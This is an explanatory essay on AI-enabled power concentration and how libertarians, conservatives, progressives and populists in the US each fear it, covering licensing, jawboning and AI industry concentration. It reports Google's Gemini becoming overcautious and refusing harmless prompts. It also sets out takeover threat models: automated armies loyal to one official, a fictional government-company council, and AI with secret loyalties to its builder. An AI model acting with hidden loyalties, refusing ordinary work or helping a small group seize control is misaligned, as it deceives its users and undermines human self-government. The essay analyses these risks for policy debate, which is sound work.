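# AI-enabled power concentration as a concern shared across left and right

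## What is AI-enabled power concentration, and why does it matter who fears it?

AI-enabled power concentration occurs when a small group of people gains far more control over society than before because it controls advanced artificial intelligence. The group might be government leaders, company executives, or both working together. Researchers worry mostly about the extreme version, in which a handful of people make every important decision and nobody else can remove them. This extreme version is a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on the scale of society or humanity, such as extinction or a lasting loss of self-government.

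Fear of concentrated power is much older than AI, and its target varies with politics. Libertarians and conservatives tend to fear officials and censors, progressives fear very rich owners, and populists distrust elites of every kind. Some advocates conclude that a warning about who will control AI could win support on both left and right. Others expect it to tie AI danger to one party and obscure the original warning. Most of the evidence on who is right comes from the United States, as do the political labels.

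*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, begins with how widely power is still spread. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of the world's $110 trillion output. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys from suppliers.

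In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get the outcomes you favour even when others resist. They count power concentration as extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A company with a huge market share meets at most the first of these conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and anyone predicting one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Many ordinary complaints about "Big Tech" do not meet that standard.

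### How AI could concentrate power

One way AI could concentrate power is by replacing the people whose cooperation leaders need. A government depends on workers who pay taxes, clerks who carry out orders and soldiers who enforce them, and all of them can refuse. Company bosses similarly depend on their staff. At its peak, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people, and by 80,000 Hours' figures it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. If AI systems can do that work, leaders no longer have to persuade all those people that the project is at least tolerable, and strikes lose their force. Stead and Hobbs add that even dictators have relied on an inner circle of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could replace those people too.

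The starkest case is military. In 1967 just 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Coups that small succeed when the rest of the army stands aside, so the plotters' main obstacle is other soldiers. An automated army that obeyed one official would remove that obstacle. Power could also concentrate more slowly, through the economy. If AI companies came to pay most of a government's taxes, the government would lose its self-interested reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. Citizens would still have the vote, since people keep that legal right when they lose their jobs. Hadshar accepts that existing institutions might hold, because voters, the media and civil society will fight to keep the power they have, but the worry is that AI could progress too fast for them to respond.

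A second route begins with a self-reinforcing lead in AI development. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement makes them better at producing the next. Researchers call a very fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the leader might pull away even if it has no special talent. If two companies follow the same exponential growth curve, with a fixed doubling time, and one is three months ahead, its proportional advantage never changes. But if growth speeds up, so that the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the next three, the advantage grows. The leader is about 19 percent bigger when the follower starts, 41 percent bigger after the follower's first doubling, and twice the follower's size after its second, even though it is still three months ahead.

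The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that growth accelerates and that the follower cannot catch up by copying or buying technology. Current market shares don't settle the matter either. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88 percent of businesses' paid access to language models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI's compounding advantages as eliminating competition. That seems too strong, because the three companies sharing that 88 percent are an oligopoly and still compete with each other.

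The remaining route is easier surveillance and persuasion. Watching a whole population used to take many people, and most of what they collected went unread. AI can read all of it. AI also makes persuasion easier. Hadshar imagines lobbying campaigns tailored to each member of Congress, and AI advisers that slightly but constantly tilt their users towards the interests of the company that made them. People who cannot tell what is happening cannot organise against it. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied part of the problem and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration without the other routes. But it is the part closest to the argument Americans are already having about platform censorship, in which private online services, now including AI chatbots, remove, demote or shape lawful speech.

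The routes also reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, influence helps a group take over institutions, and a confused public is slow to object to either.

### Who would hold the power

Much of the later disagreement turns on whom people picture at the top.

AI could concentrate power in a state. *The AI Risk Spectrum* associates this case with AI surveillance and automated government. The usual example is a social credit system, which scores citizens on their behaviour. A head of government might also acquire military AI that obeys the leader personally rather than the law. In the terms of *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a government's control can grow at the expense of the people's. But several parties can also lose control at once.

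A company could hold this power through its wealth and everyone else's dependence on its systems. It might also use what Hadshar calls secret loyalties, meaning AI that appears to serve its buyer while advancing the aims of whoever built it. If armies and ministries ran on such systems, a few executives could have power over the state that nobody voted to give them.

Power could also concentrate in a government and a company that have merged. Hadshar illustrates this for 80,000 Hours with an invented scenario, which she presents as stylised. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that matches human scientists at AI research. Fearing China, the US government pulls all American AI development into a classified project under a council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies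 generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would put 60 percent of the country's AI computing power under Apex, but the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to. The scenario shows how a government and a company could become so closely joined that asking one to restrain the other would achieve very little.

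Two people can agree that too few people will control AI and still support opposite laws, because they fear different groups. Someone who fears companies will want officials to inspect and license them, but someone who fears the state will see that oversight as the danger itself. 80,000 Hours concedes that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

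### The American groups

Which holders of AI-enabled power Americans fear depends heavily on their political tradition. The labels below cut across the two main parties, the Democrats on the left and the Republicans on the right, and one politician can fit several.

- Progressives are the left wing of the Democratic Party and its allies. They favour regulation, unions and the break-up of monopolies, and their great fear is corporate oligarchy, meaning rule, in effect, by a few very rich owners and their companies. Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, argues that concentrated wealth and power threatens constitutional democracy from the inside.
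- Libertarians want a small state and wide personal and economic freedom. They worry about surveillance, about regulators with broad discretion, and about jawboning, which is informal government pressure on private companies to suppress speech.
- National conservatives put nation, family and religion above free markets. Unlike older business-minded Republicans, they are often willing to regulate technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is a prominent example.
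- The tech right consists of technology investors and executives who have allied with the Republican Party and favour fast, lightly regulated AI. Its preferences have carried weight in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, an order that Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describe as a gift to industry lobbyists. Any claim that everybody fears concentrated AI power has to reckon with this group, because many of the others have its members in mind.
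- Populists set an honest people against a corrupt elite, and they exist on both left and right. The left-wing site behind Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026) carried a call for a movement against "AI oligarchs". Two weeks later Joel Kotkin, in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), was warning about "tech oligarchs" in a British magazine with little love for the progressive left.

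### The dilution objection

Some people who work on catastrophic AI risk would rather not count power concentration among the dangers. Their argument, the dilution objection, makes two claims. The attention claim is that a movement with limited time and credibility loses focus when it takes up another cause. *AI safety can't afford a second cause* gives the example of an astronomer who warns on television that an asteroid may hit Earth but also posts about zoning reform, which leads the audience to doubt the warning. The partisan claim is that the added cause will make AI safety, the effort to prevent such catastrophes, look like it belongs to one party, most likely the Democrats. The same essay points to climate change, which became a left-right fight even though its message was about saving the planet for everyone's children. *Preventing AI safety politicization* warns that if one party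 came to oppose safety measures completely, there would be little long-term hope of passing or keeping them. It advises against frames such as "Silicon Valley vs. Washington", which is close to how most people would describe a struggle over who controls AI.

The usual reply to the partisan claim is that fear of concentrated power belongs to no party. If conservatives and progressives each already hold a version of this fear, a warning about power does not need a party label. There may be an opening for such a warning, since *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) found in September that neither party had yet claimed the backlash against the technology industry. But climate change suggests that a shared fear may not stay shared once one party campaigns on it. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist interviewed for the economics newsletter article *The political economy of AI*, expected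 that Democrats could easily blame job losses or an AI disaster on an administration close to the industry.

The reply is much weaker against the attention claim, because a cause can appeal to both parties and still be a distraction. New allies might increase total attention by bringing their own time and money, but that has to be checked. The better answers don't depend on left and right. One is that the work overlaps. Audits that look for hidden objectives in an AI system, for instance, would catch both a system pursuing its own ends and one secretly loyal to its maker. Another is that power concentration may be part of the original danger. A reader replying to *AI safety can't afford a second cause* thought the most likely way for AI to kill everyone was by leading to dictatorship first. A reader of Transformer, an AI news site, disagreed, saying that an AI acting against its overseers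 is a separate problem and not an extension of anyone's power. The asteroid essay itself lists preventing humanity's full disempowerment among the movement's central aims, so it is not obvious that power concentration is a second cause at all. Strategists disagree about how broad a coalition to build, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* is among the articles calling for a broad one.

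### What would make the language of power an asset or a liability

Power framing presents AI danger as a question of who will control AI and who will be subject to those who do. The idea is not new. *We are fighting a shared battle* treated all the key harms from AI, near and distant, as instances of power concentration, and Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) presents local fights over data centres as part of a contest over who controls AI.

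The framing helps if it brings in allies whom talk of extinction would not have moved, or votes that a plainer message would not have won. If a senator would have voted for mandatory safety testing anyway, their dislike of billionaires adds no vote. It also matters what the new votes are for. An alliance can agree to block something without agreeing on what to do instead, and it may fall apart as soon as somebody drafts a bill, because passing a law requires agreement on the specific text. Until January 2029, a law will normally also need a Republican president's signature, which puts a safety bill at a disadvantage if Republicans regard it as a Democratic project.

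Warning about AI-enabled power concentration could alienate potential allies. Officials, and engineers and executives at AI companies, who would have cooperated on safety may feel accused. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends the term "power concentration" over the more combative "power grabs". It also worries that publicity could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble in which each side tries to act first because it fears the other will.

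The coalition could also fail by getting the wrong law passed. Anger at oligarchs or censors could produce a statute that punishes a disliked company without requiring anyone to test dangerous models. The law could shift power from executives to officials and leave it just as concentrated, or it could spread powerful AI so widely that nobody can prevent its misuse, for example in making biological weapons. Some measures that disperse power would raise other catastrophic risks, because a single developer without rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and fewer people with access means fewer who can do harm. A coalition united only by dislike of concentrated power has no way of telling which measures would raise those risks.

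## What do libertarians and conservatives fear?

Libertarians and conservatives who warn about power over AI usually have the government in mind. They worry that officials will decide which AI systems people may use and what those systems may say. They agree less about companies. Libertarians generally accept that a private company may build its own opinions into its product, while many conservatives regard a slanted chatbot as censorship even if no official asked for the slant.

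### Why libertarians fear the state more than companies

The libertarian argument starts from the state's monopoly of force. Only a government may lawfully fine people, jail them or shut their business, whereas customers can take their money elsewhere if a company treats them badly. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a 2024 article from the libertarian Cato Institute, applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that companies have every right to sell products that reflect their own biases, because users can leave. It considers government mandates the more serious threat, partly because they can stop new competitors from entering the market. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI plan clears the field* locates the real AI problem in "government itself" rather than in private misbehaviour.

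This only works if people can leave. Chatbot users can for now, since several companies offer good chatbots. But AI also affects people who never chose the system. A job applicant can't choose the employer's screening tool, and a borrower can't choose the bank's software. A libertarian can answer that there are other employers and other banks, though that answer gets weaker if most of them buy their AI from the same two or three developers.

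Much of the worry about surveillance concerns laws that sound harmless. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that online safety bills would give officials a more active role in surveilling apps and platforms. The Cato Institute makes a similar complaint about age checks for AI services and doubts that any such check can protect privacy. Conservatives in Congress have raised similar suspicions about banking. In two 2024 reports, the House Judiciary Committee accused federal law enforcement of using banks to spy on Americans. Identity checks and stored chats would supply the records that an AI system would need to watch a whole population, although none of these practices amounts to such a system.

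### Licensing and the Fable case

A licensing regime would require developers to get official approval before releasing a powerful model. Libertarians expected the danger to come from a Democratic administration. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, recalls that President Trump began his second term by rescinding a Biden-era order that made leading AI developers share safety test results with the government. But by May 2026, Trump was reportedly considering a government veto over new models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) urged him to drop the idea and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration holding back promising medicines.

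In June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing instead. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), written for Cato, describes what happened next. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everybody. Some weeks later, after private talks with the White House, Fable came back with new limits on what it could do. OpenAI meanwhile delayed its new model, reportedly at the White House's request.

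Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than an open one. The FDA at least has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. In this case, the government relied on verbal evidence, published no standard for what makes a model safe, and used a penalty that nobody in the industry expected. An administration with that much discretion could punish companies it dislikes. Londoño thinks the danger is especially high for AI because it produces speech.

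The case is good evidence that officials can take a model away from the public without explaining themselves. It is weaker evidence of political retaliation, because the White House acted after another company reported a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards), which is at least a plausible security reason. Still, the complaint has spread well beyond libertarians. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the progressive Center for American Progress both describe the June order as de facto licensing.

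Some of the critics do want rules. Londoño asks Congress for a statute that covers only significant risks and puts checks on the regulators. In a comment on a bill to create voluntary AI standards, the Cato Institute warns that such standards tend to become mandatory once government buyers and courts rely on them. Developers may then narrow what their models will discuss, it says, and it suggests limiting the bill's restrictions on content to a short list of catastrophic harms. Many people who work on catastrophic AI risk want something fairly similar.

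The Constitution also limits licensing, though nobody knows by how much. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment's free speech protections may partly cover a model's algorithms or outputs. If so, a law requiring developers to get permission before release could be vulnerable in court as a prior restraint, the legal term for making people get government approval before they speak.

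### The censorship complaint and *Murthy v. Missouri*

The conservative complaint began with social media. During the pandemic and the 2020 election, platforms removed or demoted many posts they judged false, and conservatives believe federal officials were responsible. White House spokesman Kush Desai told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that no president or movement had experienced more censorship in recent years than Trump and his supporters.

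The complaint got its main legal test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued dozens of officials and agencies in the Biden administration. Their evidence included a message from a White House official who, annoyed that Facebook had left a post up, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." Another official told the company that officials were considering their options. The White House also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A district judge ordered the officials to stop, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of the order.

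The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three on standing, the rule that only someone with a concrete injury that the court can remedy may sue. The plaintiffs wanted an order governing future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that an official would soon cause a platform to restrict one of them. To use their past injuries as evidence of that risk, they had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before it suppressed a particular plaintiff's posts. They mostly couldn't show this. Facebook had announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Several times, platforms told officials that a flagged post broke no rule. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, came closest, but Facebook began restricting her before almost all of the contacts she complained of, and those contacts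 had largely died down by the time she sued.

The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. In a footnote, it also declined to say whether the appeals court had used the right test for when government pressure turns a company's decision into the state's. People on both sides have read too much into the ruling. *SCOTUS Declines To Punish the Feds for Suppressing Social Media Speech* (Soave, 2024), in the libertarian magazine Reason, called it a green light for jawboning, but the Court never said that coercion was lawful. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Rejects Conspiracy Theory Behind Murthy v Missouri* overstates the ruling in the other direction, since the Court left the First Amendment question open.

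The Court found serious errors in the lower courts' evidence. For instance, the district judge cited a Twitter process for "censorship requests", when Twitter had been telling an official how to report accounts like one impersonating President Biden's granddaughter. But the justices accepted that officials played a role in at least some of the platforms' choices. The three dissenters, whom the Louisiana Attorney General's Office quotes with approval, saw a widespread censorship campaign. In Lawfare, a researcher whom two of the same plaintiffs sued in a related case disputes that story and says the lawsuit chilled the researchers' own speech.

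The states later won a partial victory when the Trump administration settled in March 2026. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* sets out the terms. Three federal agencies may not threaten social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, but the agencies may still criticise posts and pass on information. The Blaze welcomed the deal, but its article *Biden's COVID censorship machine takes a hit* describes the injunction as narrow and says the deal runs for ten years. The decree names Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube but no AI company, so an official who pressured a chatbot developer would not breach it, though the First Amendment would still apply.

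### From social media to chatbots

Congressional Republicans extended the complaint to AI while *Murthy* was still before the Court. In February 2024, Lukianoff (2024), who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonpartisan free-speech group, warned a House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government that both AI and AI regulation could endanger free speech. In a report that December, the House Judiciary Committee accused the federal government of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech.

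In March 2025 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen companies about alleged "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure". The committee's *Letters* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta among the recipients, as well as less obvious companies such as Adobe and Palantir. The committee labels these as letters, not subpoenas, although Jordan had subpoenaed Alphabet a week earlier over the alleged Biden-era censorship campaign.

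As of July 2026, the committee had listed no report on what the AI companies told it. The inquiry may have made progress in private, but it has yet to add public evidence to the accusation. Jordan's attention had also moved abroad. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) lists OpenAI and xAI among ten companies that he pressed for their communications with foreign "censors", chiefly in the European Union. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take over both chambers and their subpoena power in January 2027, so Jordan will soon be unable to continue.

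A better-documented attempt to pressure an AI company came from a Republican. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes how Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent OpenAI a letter in July 2025 threatening to investigate it. ChatGPT had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and Bailey treated the answer as possible consumer fraud. He had also represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where he argued that federal nudging of platforms was unconstitutional. Bailey never sued OpenAI. FIRE thinks the letter still put considerable pressure on the company, but it does not show that OpenAI changed anything as a result.

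### Gemini and the power of a default

Many conservatives believe that AI companies will build political bias into their products without pressure from officials. Their favourite example is Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Gemini had misrepresented the race of historical figures, and that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

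Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show people of various ethnicities when asked for, say, a picture of football players, but had not allowed for requests where variety made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had meant to exclude any group or rewrite history.

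That account partly supports the critics. Google had deliberately made a choice about race and applied it to every user, even if the absurd results were a mistake. But Raghavan mentions no government pressure, so the episode doesn't support the jawboning case. Libertarians can also point out that Google switched the feature off after users complained, without any law requiring it to. Conservatives were less reassured, and a 2025 federal order on "woke AI" took up their complaint.

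The episode also shows why chatbots make censorship a greater concern. When a platform takes down a post, its author can usually find out, and other people's posts on the subject remain. A chatbot gives the user a single answer without listing what it left out. Its developer can alter the answers that millions of people read by changing a default setting. This makes censorship much easier for officials, who can pressure a few developers instead of chasing individual posts.

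Gemini's mistakes were in pictures, where anyone could spot them. A slight slant in answers about taxes or immigration would be harder to notice, and people won't abandon a product over a bias they cannot see. This is a problem for the libertarian view that competition will correct private bias. Government intervention is also a problem, since some official would have to decide what a neutral answer is. Coleman, writing for FIRE in *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech*, argues that the Constitution lets governments target illegal conduct but not broadly restrict what AI may express. FIRE would rather make federal officials disclose what they say to chatbot companies about moderating content. That would expose jawboning, but it would do nothing about a slant that a company chose itself.

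### Is safety regulation the power grab?

The tech right goes further and argues that safety regulation is itself the power grab. One half of the argument is about regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it oversees. Suppose that approval for a new model costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay that, but it could bankrupt a start-up, so the large company might welcome the rule. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that pre-release costs would favor established companies such as Anthropic. It adds that the public would gain little, because AI fails in ways that even its developers can't predict, and a government certificate would mostly give a false sense of security. An essay in Lawfare warns that such laws are also hard to repeal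 unless they include an expiry date.

The other half of the worry is that officials who can refuse a licence can ask for favours in exchange for granting one. The Fable case supports the tech right on this point, but it fits poorly with the capture argument, because the companies that the government restricted in 2026 were Anthropic and OpenAI, the ones that regulation was supposed to protect. A licensing system could in principle shield big companies from competitors while also keeping them afraid of the White House, but so far there is stronger evidence for the second effect.

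One reply is to exempt small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules that apply to large AI developers as companies, instead of to particular models or uses, so a start-up would be exempt until it grew. Ball is hard to dismiss as hostile to the industry, since he later worked in the Trump White House. The proposal deals fairly well with compliance costs, but it doesn't remove the danger from officials. It might even increase that danger, because a vindictive administration could more easily use the law to pressure companies if it covered only a few of them.

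It is also unclear whether having no rules would help small firms. By 2025, three companies already dominated the business market for language models, even though there was no federal licensing law. Chips, data centres and skilled staff cost far more than most safety paperwork would. This suggests that deregulation won't fix concentration, though it doesn't prove that deregulation causes it. Some Republicans have drawn a similar conclusion. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, helped to defeat it. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* recounts her fear that it would let Big Tech keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Vice President J.D. Vance, by contrast, defended federal preemption, meaning a national law that bars states from making or enforcing their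 own rules, as a way to stop "progressive" states from controlling AI.

Another objection is that licensing releases may regulate the wrong thing. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, in an article carried by the advocacy group Encode, points out that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. Extra barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and would lengthen the time in which only the company has the model. This is a serious drawback for anyone worried about AI-enabled power concentration, because a licence meant to restrain a developer could leave it with a powerful system that neither the public nor independent experts can examine.

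### What counts as concentrated power

Libertarians fear any official power to approve models, monitor users or pressure developers, whichever party holds it, and any company that acts on the government's behalf. They generally do not fear wealth, market share or a biased product, as long as customers have alternatives. Most conservatives who complain of censorship would add private platforms and chatbots that treat their views unfairly. National conservatives such as Josh Hawley, and populists such as Steve Bannon, go further and object to the companies' power itself. The tech right mainly fears regulators and any large developer it suspects of wanting regulation.

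Libertarians and conservatives should all be able to recognise concentrated power in an army of machines that obeyed only the president, or in a secret council of officials and executives that ran the country's AI. A company that pulls far ahead without government help is the difficult case. Cato reasons that private power is tolerable because customers can leave, which implies that a company nobody could leave would also threaten liberty. Some libertarians may accept that, but they would probably ask first which regulation had kept competitors out, and they would be reluctant to give officials the job of ending the company's dominance.

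## What do progressives and populists fear?

Progressives argue that customers who want to leave an AI company have almost no independent alternative, since most of its competitors run on the same few companies' computers. They therefore doubt that the libertarian reason for tolerating private power, that customers can leave, applies to AI. Right-wing populists also fear the companies, but they object to the owners' beliefs and loyalties as well as their wealth.

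### How ownership turns into political power

The most detailed progressive account is *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticised the technology industry. It argues, as progressive politicians do, that a few firms own the computers, data and routes to customers that AI needs, grow rich from owning them, use their wealth to buy political influence, and use that influence to protect what they own.

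The loop starts with computing power, most of which AI developers have to rent. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the report's second chapter, describes how Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing and in return secured billions of dollars in cloud purchases and a 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic took investment from Amazon and Google, which also sell cloud computing. So the start-ups that look most like challengers make money for the incumbents. They also need the incumbents' help to reach customers. Google could put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, a business that a federal court had already found to be an illegal monopoly. When the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. (In September 2025 the judge let Google keep it.)

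DeepSeek is a difficult case for the theory that dominance comes from owning scarce computers. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest for a fraction of the computing cost. If the theory is right, cheap models ought to hurt the companies that own the computers. Nvidia's shares did fall nearly 17 percent in a day after the news reached investors, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose the same day. The AI Now Institute explains that cheaper models save money for companies that already have customers, and that demand for computing keeps growing because people use more of it when it gets cheaper. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the big firms win whether computing is scarce or plentiful. The theory also has to account for xAI, owned by Elon Musk, the richest man in the world. It built its own data centre in Memphis,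 which suggests that a newcomer with a rich enough owner can do without the big cloud companies.

Concentrated ownership of AI could also concentrate wealth. In a Fox News article, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, asks why any business would hire a person if AI and robots could cut its labour costs by 80 or 90 percent. Money that used to go to workers would go to the people who own the machines. Sanders gives no source for that figure. In October 2025 he released an estimate, which Common Dreams reported, that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, including those of 89 percent of fast food workers and 40 percent of registered nurses. That is an estimate of what AI could do, and employers might adopt it much more slowly.

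A free-market economist would object that competition could pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. This is a fair point, and it shows how much the progressive argument depends on its first step. Three or four companies selling equally good AI could probably keep much of the money, but none could if many companies sold it.

Before chatbots were popular, progressives were already arguing that wealth leads to political influence. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, then running for president, argued in *Here's How We Can Break Up Big Tech* that the largest technology companies had too much power over the economy, society and democracy. She proposed barring companies with over $25 billion in annual revenue from both running an online marketplace and selling on it. The equivalent worry in AI is that Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent computers to developers they also compete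 with.

In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published in the Wall Street Journal, Sanders blames Congress's failure to regulate AI on the industry, which he says has spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders warns of 'the most transformative economic revolution'* reports that on his "Fight Oligarchy" tour he accused billionaires and super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, of trying to "own and control" Congress.

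It isn't clear that the spending caused the inaction. Congress struggles to pass laws on most subjects, including ones that no rich industry cares about. The industry also lost an important fight in the summer of 2025, when the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. It did better with the president, whose order that December targeted the same state laws. The industry's money seems to have secured access to the White House more reliably than votes in the Senate.

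The firms then use their influence to protect their position. The AI Now Institute points to data-centre tax exemptions worth billions of dollars, and to the race with China, which companies cite both when they ask for public support and when they resist regulation. It also emphasises how AI affects customers and workers. Companies use AI to set individual prices for groceries and taxi rides based on what they know about each customer, and employers use it to supervise workers, who may not know that the system exists and usually can't contest its decisions.

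Most of these concerns would still apply if AI stopped improving tomorrow, as the AI Now Institute argues. It regards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, as a myth that helps the companies. It recommends making AI "a fight about power, not progress" and complains that talk of existential risk is disconnected from most people's lives. This is something like the dilution objection in reverse, since AI Now treats extinction as the distraction. Its low opinion of the technology now looks mistaken, but stronger AI gives more reason to worry about who owns it. Sanders raises both concerns in each of his two articles, beginning with jobs and billionaires and turning to possible human extinction near the end.

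### Are the companies and the state fusing?

AI Now also claims that AI is "embedding corporate interests into state apparatuses and vice versa". When *Artificial Power* came out, developers were losing billions of dollars a year, so they wanted subsidies and steady public contracts, many of them with the military or the police, while the government wanted to stay ahead of China and treated the industry as a national asset. In November 2025 OpenAI took back a suggestion that the government should stand behind the financing of its data centres. The AI Now Institute (2025) responded that "a slow bailout" had already begun. Hard Reset, a technology publication, introduced an interview with AI Now's Sarah Myers West by describing OpenAI, Oracle and Meta as angling for "long-term marriages with the Trump administration".

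The AI Now Institute's most striking example is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Musk led in early 2025. Its staff got access to federal data while Musk owned an AI company that could have trained models on it. AI Now acknowledged that nobody outside DOGE knew what it was doing with the data, so the example shows only that Musk had an opportunity and a conflict of interest.

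"Fusing" is too strong a word for most of these cases. A company that takes a tax break or sells software to the army has a reason to stay on good terms with the government, but the two can still come into conflict, as they did in 2026 when the White House stopped Anthropic from offering its Fable model to foreigners and OpenAI delayed a release. The government had more power in that dispute, whereas a businessman had more in the case of DOGE. Neither case closely resembles the joint council of officials and executives in 80,000 Hours' scenario, though either might be an early stage of one.

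The claim does give progressives something in common with the free-market right. The AI Now Institute points out that free-market groups have also attacked tax breaks for data centres. A libertarian would just end the subsidies, while a progressive would also want the government to regulate the companies.

### Hawley at the National Conservatism Conference

The National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, is a yearly gathering of politicians, officials and intellectuals from the nationalist right. According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), earlier meetings had discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture. In September 2025, the focus shifted to AI. Nguyen reported in The Verge's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half the panels were explicitly about technology, and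 that almost every speaker distrusted the industry.

Senator Josh Hawley gave the most prominent speech. He began with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who found a plant that would restore his youth but lost it to a snake. He said technology executives are on the same quest and that their creed is transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the body, eventually including death. He conceded that a billionaire's wish to live forever is nobody else's business, but he thought the creed was fundamentally elitist. He quoted Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist and a eugenicist, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley concluded from this that transhumanists despise ordinary people and want to rule in their place.

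A sentence from 1957 is weak evidence of what executives want now, and some conservatives were unconvinced. The American Conservative published a rebuttal that called transhumanism "a fringe notion" and a silly choice for the right's main enemy.

The rest of Hawley's argument does not depend on transhumanism. He said that every recent innovation from the technology industry had moved power "from us to them". In his account, the companies record what people do, sell their attention and decide who may speak. AI would put millions out of work, starting with the country's 3.5 million truckers, and make the owners even more powerful. UnHerd (2025) quoted him as warning of "a new kind of caste system" in which genetically modified people would rule over the rest. Hawley wanted the government to inspect the most advanced AI systems and companies to report every time they replaced a worker with a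 machine. He also wanted to reserve some work for humans, including driving and giving critical medical advice.

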